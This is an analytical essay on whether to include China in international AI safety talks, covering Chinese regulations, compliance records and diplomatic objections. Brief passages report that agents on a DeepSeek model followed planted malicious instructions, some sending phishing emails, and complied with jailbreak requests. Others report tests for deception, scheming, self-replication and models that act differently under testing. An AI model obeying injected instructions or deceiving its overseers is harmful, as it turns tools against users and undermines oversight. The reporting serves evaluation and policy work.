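The first three premises show only that it would be good if China adopted safety measures, not that inviting it to a summit would help. Garfinkel and Heim argued that an invitation would help because China is more likely to adopt a framework if it can legitimately see itself as one of the creators. They drew on an expert workshop held in 2023 by GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance.

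Singer reported that concern about catastrophic risks had grown inside China's AI community in the year after Bletchley, and that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the summit. This suggests that inviting China may have helped, but the concern could have grown for other reasons. Prominent Chinese academics had already signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as Garfinkel and Heim noted. Henshall reports that Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, co-wrote a call for tighter regulation of advanced AI, published a week before the summit. Models also became much more capable in the year after it, which might have worried Chinese officials even without an invitation from Britain.

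Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on military affairs, gave Henshall a reason to doubt that including China would achieve much. He said American diplomats commonly complain that they try to keep shared concerns such as climate, space debris and biological risks separate from the wider rivalry, but that China "chronically subordinates" them to it. He also suggested that Beijing might push for strict international rules if it decided that export controls had put American AI out of reach, since the rules would slow America down. In that case, China's support would be a response to the export controls and might fade if it caught up.

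Robert Trager of Oxford University replied by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to while on very bad terms. The comparison works best for capabilities that neither the United States nor China wants anyone to have. As Singer pointed out, no government wants an AI model to make it easy for terrorists to build a bioweapon, whichever country the model comes from. The treaty is a weaker precedent for limiting what the two powers build for themselves, because its purpose was to stop weapons spreading to others.

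More recent events give Trager some support. In *China should be at UK’s AI summit, says Labour’s Darren Jones* (2023), UKTN reported that the Labour MP thought China "ought to be" at the summit but accepted that tension with Washington would keep military AI off the agenda. Three years later, by Bessent's account in The Straits Times, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That same week the US commerce department tightened China's access to advanced chips. So the rivalry did not prevent a narrow agreement, though other countries would need some way to verify whether it had changed either country's behaviour.

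The case for inclusion can hold even if China probably won't cooperate, but only if its cooperation would make a large difference. In the invented example, suppose that including the outsider would wreck the insiders' own agreement, so that each insider's risk stays at 1%. Inclusion is still the better bet if it has more than about a one-in-four chance of cutting the outsider's risk to 1%. If it could at most halve the outsider's risk, the chance would have to be nearly one in two.

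### Inviting China early

Several people at the GovAI workshop thought the summit might be the only opportunity to bring China into productive talks. The OECD, the G7 and US-convened meetings would probably exclude it, and the UN might struggle to make progress. They also thought China's AI policy had a temporary "plasticity". Once Beijing had written its own rules and taken public positions, it would have less reason to adopt ideas from elsewhere, especially if Western states had begun drafting them without China.

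One attendee disagreed and thought China's presence would make the summit less productive. Inviting China could also put off other governments, which was a real drawback. Roberts named Japan among the opponents of the invitation, and Air Street Press wrote that the EU and the United States had also objected. Garfinkel and Heim thought smaller side meetings would partly solve the problem, and Britain did hold some sessions without China.

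China attended the three summits after Bletchley, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to a new round of talks on AI safety, so the fear that Bletchley was the only chance turned out to be wrong. It is less clear whether Chinese policy was malleable in 2023. In October of that year, Chatham House observed that China already had detailed AI regulations, and Xi had by then launched his own governance initiative, so some of the positions that workshop participants wanted to influence were already public. The argument from malleability applies more strongly today to rules that nobody has drafted yet than it did to the 2023 invitation.

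### What the talks teach Washington

Talks that produce no agreement might still be worth holding for what each side learns. Alicia Kearns made an early version of this argument when she said that Britain needed to understand China's AI better. In July 2026 former American officials made it on grounds of national security. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking is how Washington gets "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

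This argument does not depend on China keeping any promise, so it holds even if Drexel is right. But Chu went on to ask whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". If that is what Washington hopes to get from the talks, Chinese officials have good reason to say as little as possible and to look for American weaknesses in return. Berry responded to the risk of leaks by saying that the summit covered only safety and that Britain would share innovations only with its allies. It is harder to keep safety and innovations separate when engineers are comparing tests than in a minister's speech.

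Washington can also learn a good deal without talks. AISI and CAISI could test what GLM-5.2 could do by running it themselves. They cannot do this with a model that a Chinese company has not released, and they cannot learn from testing what Beijing would do if such a model got out of control. Officials are most useful on questions about how Beijing would respond, and an honest answer would help a great deal in an emergency.

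### Legitimacy

The remaining argument is about who has the right to write rules for everyone. Wu Zhaohui told the opening session at Bletchley that an AI governance framework "needs wide consensus" and global participation, according to NDTV. A South China Morning Post commentary that November said the world could not solve such problems unless the key actors took part. John Tasioulas, another of the RUSI contributors, wanted treaties to restrict military and other uses of AI that threaten life on a massive scale, and thought it essential to engage pragmatically with states that are not liberal democracies.

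International AI rules are harder for China to dismiss if it helped write them, and harder for other countries to dismiss as a way of protecting a Western lead. But taking part also gives China some legitimacy. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told Henshall that China was using advanced computer vision for surveillance at home, somewhat contrary to the values it endorses in international agreements. A summit that welcomes China as a co-author of principles for responsible AI can make that surveillance look more respectable. Hosts can limit this effect by keeping the text to dangers such as engineered diseases, where China has an interest in safety whatever its views on civil liberties.

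## What China says and does about AI risk

Limiting international talks to dangers such as engineered diseases and loss of control helps only if the Chinese government worries about those dangers. Its leaders have said for three years, in much the same words, that they do. But the rules for Chinese companies are mostly about what chatbots tell the public, and outside testers have found weak safeguards in some of the best-known Chinese models.

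The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises AI *anquan* might mean protection from a model that escapes its operators' control, a foreign hacker, or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. Translators have to pick one English word, and their choice can make a statement sound closer to Western concerns than it was.

### What Chinese leaders say

When Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, his government called for AI to always remain under human control and for a testing system based on levels of risk. In the same text, it asked for a greater say for developing countries and condemned "technological monopolies", a complaint aimed largely at American export controls.

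Premier Li Qiang presented a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about spreading the benefits of AI, for example through infrastructure, shared data, common standards and help for poorer countries. On safety, the plan proposes risk assessments, a testing system, and ways for countries to share information about threats and respond to emergencies.

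In a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented the Initiative and the Action Plan as balancing development with safety. They also argued that export controls had failed to stop AI from spreading and were making other countries less willing to cooperate on its risks.

Xi has since raised human control with Trump twice. At their September 2026 meeting in Washington, he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, he said they should coordinate to guard against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) from Xinhua, China's official news agency. A day earlier, he had talked about AI to Asia-Pacific leaders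 mainly as a source of growth, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*.

The phrase about human control dates from 2023, so Xi did not invent it to please Trump. But he can repeat it without committing to anything specific, because neither the Initiative nor the accounts of his meetings with Trump explain which systems would count as out of control or what a developer would have to do about one.

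China's security officials sometimes mean something quite different by AI risk. In a September 2026 article, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian news report, says he had warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. Western governments worry about infrastructure too, but political security in China means above all the security of Communist Party rule. Chinese and British officials could therefore agree that AI poses grave risks while having largely different risks in mind.

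### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, because he thought a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Vesti.bg reported this as a rejection of the slowdown, but it quoted nothing from Guo about the pace of development. He may have been objecting mainly to Amodei's wish to combine restraint with an American lead. The state-run Global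 Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington was restricting China's access to compute.

The United States was not offering a slowdown either. The day before Guo spoke, Trump played down calls for one and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the United States proposed limits on both countries.

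### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

The Chinese maxim that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" helps explain why Beijing can take the risks seriously and still refuse to slow down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) quotes the maxim, citing the work of Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment.

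The maxim implies that slowing AI development makes a country less secure, whereas people usually think of regulation as giving up some growth for more security. The reasoning is that a country that falls behind in AI will depend on foreign chips and models, have a weaker economy and armed forces, and be vulnerable to a rival cutting off its supplies. A Chinese regulator who wants to hold back a model therefore has to argue that releasing it is more dangerous than falling behind.

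Testing, emergency plans and research are easy for China to accept because they hardly slow development. A cap on training or a long delay before release is much harder to accept, especially if American companies would not face the same limit.

Baker and colleagues connect the maxim with what they describe as Beijing's retreat from stricter safety proposals. China's rules on generative AI show how such a retreat can happen. The regulator's draft of April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate. By July it had reduced this to a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy, since no developer could have met the original standard. The change concerned the reliability of chatbots and had little to do with catastrophic risk, but a government that cares a great deal about controlling information still loosened a rule that would have held its industry back.

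American politicians have used a similar argument. Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists appear to have reversed a push for regulation in Congress by warning that strict rules would let China take the lead from America. Each country can cite the other as a reason not to regulate.

The maxim also has a weakness, because falling behind is worse than a small accident, and perhaps a serious one, but not worse than a permanent loss of human control. Anyone who thought such a loss likely would have to treat development as the greater threat. Officials who rely on the maxim must therefore think that such a loss is unlikely, that it is distant, or that someone else will cause it whatever China does.

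### An organisation based in Shanghai

China also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Xi promoted it that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that Trump did not attend. Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*, a Greek news report, says Xi told the leaders that WAICO could set rules for governing AI and make the technology a public good. The report describes the plan as a way to present China as an alternative to the United States.

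On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty. The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. *بقيادة صينية* (Arab48, 2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil, although Xinhua does not mention Brazil among its examples. Arab48 counts ten African and twelve Asian members. Together with the members named from other regions, these make 28 of the 29, so at most one member can be from North America or western Europe.

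The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's summary includes no duty to test models, report accidents or limit what anyone builds. Even if the full agreement had such a duty, it would not apply to the leading American AI companies.

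WAICO is better suited to spreading Chinese technology and standards. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars and named the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as partners, according to *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), from the Greek technology news site InfoCom. In the same speech he called for more awareness of risk and for human control of AI, and opposed stretching the idea of national security, presumably to criticise American chip controls. Officials who have trained on Chinese systems may well buy them later, and Chinese companies would benefit if those officials' governments adopted Chinese technical standards.

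The offer may still be genuine. Most of the world's governments were not at Bletchley, and many care more about getting access to AI than about its most remote dangers. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. China still says it wants the United Nations to play the central role. Guo repeated this in September 2026, at the same press conference where he called talks with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

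### What the rules cover

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does, but most of what it has written about catastrophic risk is not in its binding rules.

| Document | Force | Catastrophic risk | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | Voluntary guidance | Covers weapons and loss of control | Covers disinformation and harmful content |
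| Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | Binding | No specific duties | Require lawful content, with assessment and registration for influential public services |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content (2025) | Binding | No specific duties | Require visible and hidden labels |

A national committee on cybersecurity standards published the first version of the Framework in September 2024. It covered risks ranging from faulty data to the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI models, as well as the possibility that an AI system might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. In the September 2025 revision, the committee made preventing loss of control a governing principle and suggested grading a system's risk by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. These concerns are similar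 to those in the Bletchley Declaration, and in places go beyond them. But the Framework is guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

The generative AI measures have been law since August 2023. They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard sets out how to test a model for compliance. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%. The risks fall into five groups: breaches of socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as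 medicine. None of the groups covers whether the model can help build a weapon or evade its operators.

The measures also exempt research and internal use that a company does not offer to the public. This exemption makes sense for a rule about public content, because an unreleased model cannot mislead the public. But it leaves a large gap in addressing loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory before a model is released.

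Since September 2025, the labelling duties have required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video both visibly and in the file's metadata. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe these duties and the generative AI measures as responses to dangers such as deepfakes and cybercrime. Labels may well help against fraud, but they would not stop somebody using a downloaded model to plan a biological attack.

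Even so, the rules on content give Beijing some of the tools it would need to control more serious risks. Companies are used to registering models and submitting test results, and officials can order a service off the market. The government could add a group of questions to the existing tests to check whether a model helps with biological weapons, which would be much easier than creating a regulator from scratch.

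### What companies and laboratories do

Chinese companies have made safety promises at home as well as abroad. In December 2024, months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, 17 companies signed a domestic set organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek were among them. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, protect data, be more open about how their systems work and fund research on frontier safety. The promises are voluntary, and most are too general for an outsider to judge whether a company has broken them.

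The most detailed Chinese work on catastrophic risk comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, which attended Bletchley. In July 2025 they published a framework for managing frontier risks that uses two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should add safeguards and limit who can use it. A "red line" marks a risk that nobody should accept, and crossing it means suspending development or deployment. The laboratory tested a range of recent models, Chinese and foreign, against these lines:

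| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research by AI | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most were below it; some reasoning models crossed it |
| Deception and scheming | Most were below it; some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most crossed it |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Testers could not rule out that most had crossed it |

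No model crossed a red line. These results are now old, and the cyberattack result is probably out of date because models' cyber skills improved so much in 2026. The tests are still good evidence that researchers working for a Chinese state-backed body take deception and self-replication seriously enough to measure them. They are weaker evidence about Chinese industry, because the framework does not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other company building the leading models.

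American testers have looked more at whether Chinese models refuse harmful requests. In the autumn of 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. One test used agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The testers planted malicious instructions in material the agents handled, to see whether they would abandon their task. Agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as those running the leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malicious software in a simulated environment.

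CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get round a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. In a separate test, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

These results should be read with caution because CAISI is part of the government of the US, China's main rival, and it tested models that DeepSeek has since replaced. The figure of 12 is a ratio, not a measure of how often the agents obeyed. A model that answers a malicious request may also answer it badly. But safeguards barely hindered AISI's cyber tests of two newer Chinese models, so the weakness was not confined to one developer or one year.

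CAISI's results on harmful requests and party narratives also fit what Chinese law does and does not require. The government makes companies test for political content but not for resistance to this kind of attack. DeepSeek's models repeat the party's line more often than American models do, and R1-0528 had very little resistance to the attack. Training data may explain some of the political bias, but the comparison suggests that Chinese developers can shape what a model says when they have to.

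The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 AI Safety Index gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. Anthropic, the best of the seven companies graded, received a C+. The index partly rewards companies for publishing their own safety policies, which is less common in China, where companies expect the state to write the rules. The grades may therefore overstate the difference in actual safety between the Chinese companies and the others.

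### Concern or strategy?

One reading of this record is that Beijing is sincerely worried but feels unable to act while competing with the United States. The best evidence is work that has little diplomatic value. The Framework, written for Chinese companies, describes loss of control in stark terms, and Shanghai AI Laboratory published unflattering results about the models it tested. The development-first maxim also explains why sincere concern would produce guidance and research but few limits.

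Another reading is that Beijing uses AI governance mainly to win influence over developing countries and regain access to technology. WAICO and the training places are the clearest evidence that it wants influence. Chinese leaders also rarely discuss AI cooperation for long without complaining of monopolies or export controls, which suggests that they want access to technology. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said of the November 2026 summit that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI just days after Washington had announced new curbs, and promising to cooperate on safety is an easy way to keep Trump friendly.

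Much of the evidence fits both readings. A government that feared AI would want an incident channel, and so would one that wanted goodwill in Washington. China probably also has more than one motive. When Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, it wanted both to reduce the dangers of AI and to look like a leader in the field.

The main reason to doubt that Beijing is sincere about AI risk is that it has not taken even easy steps. Requiring developers to test whether their most capable models can help with biological weapons before releasing them would hardly slow them down, so competition with America is a poor excuse for not doing it. But it is also hard to argue that China raises these risks only for the sake of access to technology. If talk of loss of control were meant only for foreigners, Chinese standard-setters would have little reason to include it in guidance for Chinese companies.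 The most likely explanation is that some officials and many researchers are worried, but the leadership cares more about political stability and keeping up with the United States.

That would still leave room for useful talks. At a Brookings event in October 2026, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan suggested that the two countries exchange methods for assessing loss of control and for testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. Neither exchange requires China to slow down, so the development-first doctrine is no obstacle. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was the wrong model for now, partly because the two sides see the risks differently. Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed that official talks at least give people in China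 a "green light from the top" to discuss the subject.

A binding Chinese rule on dangerous capabilities would be much stronger evidence of concern than another statement about human control, particularly if it covered models that companies use only internally. A decision by a leading Chinese developer to hold back a model because it failed a safety test would also be much stronger evidence than another statement.

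## The case against including China

People who opposed inviting China in 2023 gave several different reasons, often in the same letter or interview. There were five main objections:

- China will not keep what it agrees to.
- Its presence will weaken what everyone else can agree to.
- An invitation makes a repressive government look respectable.
- Talks will leak technical knowledge.
- Talks will slow down the side that is ahead.

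The objections to including China need separate answers, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Inspections would make it harder for China to cheat, for example, but they would also give each country's inspectors a closer look at the other's technology.

### What Truss wrote

In an October 2023 letter to Sunak, quoted at length in City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*, Liz Truss argued mainly that China would not keep its agreements, citing its "cavalier attitude to international law". She also said that the Chinese state had used technology to help oppress millions of people, and that it saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". As a precedent, she cited Oliver Dowden's 2020 decision, as digital secretary, to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks.

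The Huawei precedent is a poor guide to whether China should be invited to summits. A delegate leaves after two days, but network equipment stays in place for years, and a government with influence over the manufacturer might use it to spy or to cut off service. The precedent would be more relevant if Britain were proposing to let Chinese engineers work inside its AI safety institute.

She is right that China treats AI as a matter of national security, but so do the American and British governments. This gives China a reason to resist limits on its own AI, but it doesn't show that China would break limits it had accepted. Only her claim about international law can be tested against past events. Three cases are useful because their outcomes differed: a promise about hacking, a ban on an industrial gas and a ruling on the South China Sea.

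### Hacking for commercial gain

In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. They did not rule out spying on each other for military or political purposes. Sceptics at the time called the agreement a diplomatic formality.

The most detailed early evidence is in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye studied 72 groups of hackers that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 break-ins to the networks of companies and public bodies between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) shows a fall of over 90% in monthly break-ins, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

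However, most of the fall came too early for the agreement to have caused it. The numbers began dropping in mid-2014, over a year before Xi and Obama met. FireEye attributed this to Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and pressure from Washington, which had charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions by the summer of 2015. FireEye also noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit, and thought Beijing might have reduced the hacking to avoid embarrassment.

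The count is also an imperfect measure of compliance, because it includes break-ins for military purposes, which the agreement allowed, and covers only what FireEye could see, mostly through its customers. Thirteen groups were still breaking into corporate networks after the agreement. One of them collected data on navigation software from an American technology company, but that software has both military and commercial uses, so an outsider could not tell whether the theft broke the agreement. Some hackers may have become harder to detect. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute told MIT Technology Review that China had probably moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precisely targeted theft.

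The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. According to Bloomberg, he said the US government had seen a resurgence of hacking and attempted theft over the previous year. But the South China Morning Post also reported him as saying that the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 and that compliance was not black and white.

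The Council on Foreign Relations has suggested that Beijing may never have intended to give up commercial hacking and saw a chance to gain a diplomatic advantage. That would fit Truss's view of China, and she could have cited the case. But Sunak could have cited it too. If FireEye was right about the causes, Washington achieved a large reduction in hacking by threatening penalties, and the written promise was only part of the reason for it.

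### The gas that was supposed to be gone

Manufacturers used CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty to which China is a party, required countries to end production of the gas by 2010. Atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that global emissions had unexpectedly begun to rise in 2013. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise to eastern China.

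Scientists detected the rise and fall in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China without needing China's permission. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan frequently measure gases in the air, including air blown over from mainland China. Scientists combine the measurements with a computer model of the winds to estimate how much gas each region released. Park, Western and colleagues (2021) used this method in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* to estimate annual emissions of 7,200 tonnes for 2008–2012 and 5,000 tonnes for 2019. The 2019 figure was about 10,000 tonnes below the average for 2014–2017, which implies that emissions had roughly doubled and then fallen below their earlier level. The uncertainties are large (about 3,000 tonnes either way on the size of the fall), but too small to account for it.

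By the time of the 2019 study, Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal factories, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Park and colleagues suggested that early reporting and action by the Chinese government and industry had perhaps prevented a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. The researchers dated the fall in production to 2017–2018 because emissions of two related chemicals fell a year or two before those of CFC-11. Some of the fall may have come before the first scientific report, and so may not have been a response to it. Old foam also leaks slowly, and eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than it did before 2013.

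The treaty was broken on Chinese territory for several years, but it isn't clear that Beijing chose to break it. The most likely culprits are companies that used the banned gas because it was cheaper, and local officials who didn't notice or ignored the violations. The same could easily happen with AI. Beijing might sincerely promise that no Chinese developer would release a dangerous model without testing it, then fail to control one of the country's many developers. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, although only a few are close to the frontier.

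### The South China Sea

In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled, in a case brought by the Philippines, that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights over most of the South China Sea. The ruling was binding under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified. China refused to take part in the case, argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, and declared the ruling void. It has kept its claims and its artificial islands.

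Beijing had given plenty of warning in 2014. According to FireEye's timeline of China's regional disputes, Beijing told the Philippines to stop going "down the wrong track", rejected a proposed freeze on island-building, and said its construction work was entirely within its sovereignty.

This case supports Truss more strongly than the other two, because China openly defied a binding ruling and has suffered little for it. But China had never agreed to the outcome, only to a general treaty whose procedures it said did not apply. That differs from signing a specific promise and then cheating. Other great powers have done the same as China. The United States, for example, rejected a 1986 International Court of Justice ruling over its support for rebels in Nicaragua. Barring governments from AI talks for defying a court would therefore exclude both of the leading AI powers.

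### Which promises China kept

| Commitment | What happened | Could outsiders see a breach? | What would compliance cost Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on CFC-11 | Illegal production, then a return to earlier emission levels | Yes, from air samples taken abroad | Little: the closure of some factories |
| 2015 promise on commercial hacking | Far fewer break-ins, then a partial relapse | Partly: hackers hide, and their motives are often unclear | A useful source of foreign technology |
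| 2016 South China Sea ruling | Open refusal | Yes, plainly | Territorial claims that the leadership treats as a matter of sovereignty |

The difficulty of complying explains the pattern better than visibility alone or legal force. China corrected the violation that was easy to correct and defied the ruling that would have required it to give up something its leaders care about a great deal. Hacking was in between, and there China's behaviour seems to have varied with how likely Washington was to punish it. China built the islands in the South China Sea even though everybody could see them, and the ruling it defied was binding, while its promise on hacking was not.

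Three cases cannot prove a rule, and a different three might suggest another one. But these cases are hard to reconcile with Truss's claim that China will not abide by anything. They support a narrower claim, that China, probably like most governments, tends to break very burdensome commitments when nobody can impose serious consequences for doing so.

The narrower claim has different implications for different promises about AI:

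- A duty to test whether models help with biological weapons would be cheap to obey, and foreigners could repeat the tests on any open-weight model.
- A promise not to publish the parameters of dangerous models would be easy to monitor, since a company cannot publish a model in secret. It would cost Chinese companies more, because many of them compete by giving their models away.
- A limit on the models that companies train and use internally would be both costly and easy to hide. Here Truss's warning is at its strongest.

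The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 does badly by this standard. It was not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. If it succeeded, each human check would slow it down. Commanders in both countries would then be tempted to skip the checks, and neither country could easily tell whether the other had done so.

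### How China's presence could weaken an agreement

Including China may make an agreement worse, even if China keeps it. Someone at the GovAI workshop opposed inviting China. Garfinkel and Heim said this person might have been right, because more participants would disagree and people might discuss some important topics less freely with Chinese officials in the room.

This objection rests on a trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it requires of them. If everyone has to consent, the agreement can require no more than the most reluctant country will accept, so adding a reluctant country weakens it. The economist Scott Barrett has studied this trade-off in environmental treaties, where governments can choose between requiring a lot of a few countries and a little of nearly all of them.

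*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement is one that changes their behavior little. A promise not to do something that nobody wanted to do has no depth, whatever its wording.

Downs and colleagues argued that a high rate of compliance may only show that treaties ask for very little, because states seldom negotiate treaties that they expect to violate. They were replying to scholars who had found that states usually comply even when nobody punishes violations. These scholars concluded that most violations come from vague wording or a lack of capacity, and that consultation, help and openness work better than penalties. Downs and colleagues compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who attends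 concerts to find out whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She hears very few wrong notes and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

The paper illustrates the point with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each country can deter the other only by threatening to suspend cooperation. With an interest rate of 5% per period, a tariff cut of 5% requires the threat of a two-period suspension. Even a threat to end cooperation forever can support a cut of no more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but in general, deeper agreements need stronger punishments.

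By this reasoning, the vague Bletchley Declaration could not show whether China would keep a demanding agreement. The CFC-11 case better fits the more optimistic school. After outsiders published the evidence, emissions soon fell to their old level without sanctions on China. But closing some factories is a modest demand. China's promise on hacking was more demanding, and its compliance weakened over time.

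A shallow agreement can still be worth having if the right country joins. In the invented example of six developers, where the outsider is by far the most dangerous, a strict agreement that halves the insiders' risk lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 14.4% to 12.2%. A diluted agreement that includes the outsider would achieve the same reduction by cutting every developer's risk by only about 16%.

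If the most dangerous developer would already be covered without China, the strict agreement does far more than the diluted one, which would have to cut everyone's risk by about 47% to match it. China's membership would then not justify a noticeably weaker text. The dilution objection is therefore stronger if the worst danger is in the United States than if it is in China, and nobody has established which is the case.

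The argument that including China dilutes agreements also depends on everyone having to sign the same text, which was not the case at Bletchley or Seoul. At both summits other governments pursued testing plans that China did not join, so its presence did not stop them from going further. Nobody knows what Britain would have proposed at Bletchley had it not wanted China's signature, so some dilution may have happened before negotiations began. But the Bletchley Declaration was a compromise among 28 countries, and since 2025 the United States has been at least as reluctant as China to accept demanding global commitments.

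The loss of frankness is harder to avoid. A British official who thinks an American model is badly protected will not want to say so with a Chinese official listening. Separate sessions help, but they may give those left out the impression that the real decisions are being made elsewhere.

### Respectability

Iain Duncan Smith objected more to China itself than to the likely results of inviting it. He told the Daily Mail that China should be left out because it was not part of the "free world", according to HuffPost UK. He also said the government's stance "smells of appeasement", Forrest and Devlin reported. Truss also complained that the Chinese state used technology for oppression.

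One argument against including China is that a democracy should not honour a government that uses AI to watch and control its people, whatever the diplomatic benefits. This argument does not depend on exclusion changing anything in China, and evidence about compliance does not answer it. Inviting the government makes it look respectable, which harms the people under surveillance, who had no say in the invitation.

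However, a rule that only free countries may attend would also have excluded Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which signed the Bletchley Declaration and are not democracies. Duncan Smith would need to explain why China's repression disqualified it while theirs did not. The obvious answer is that China is more powerful and a greater threat to Britain, but that reason is based on security rather than principle. It also supports including China, because China's power is why its models matter.

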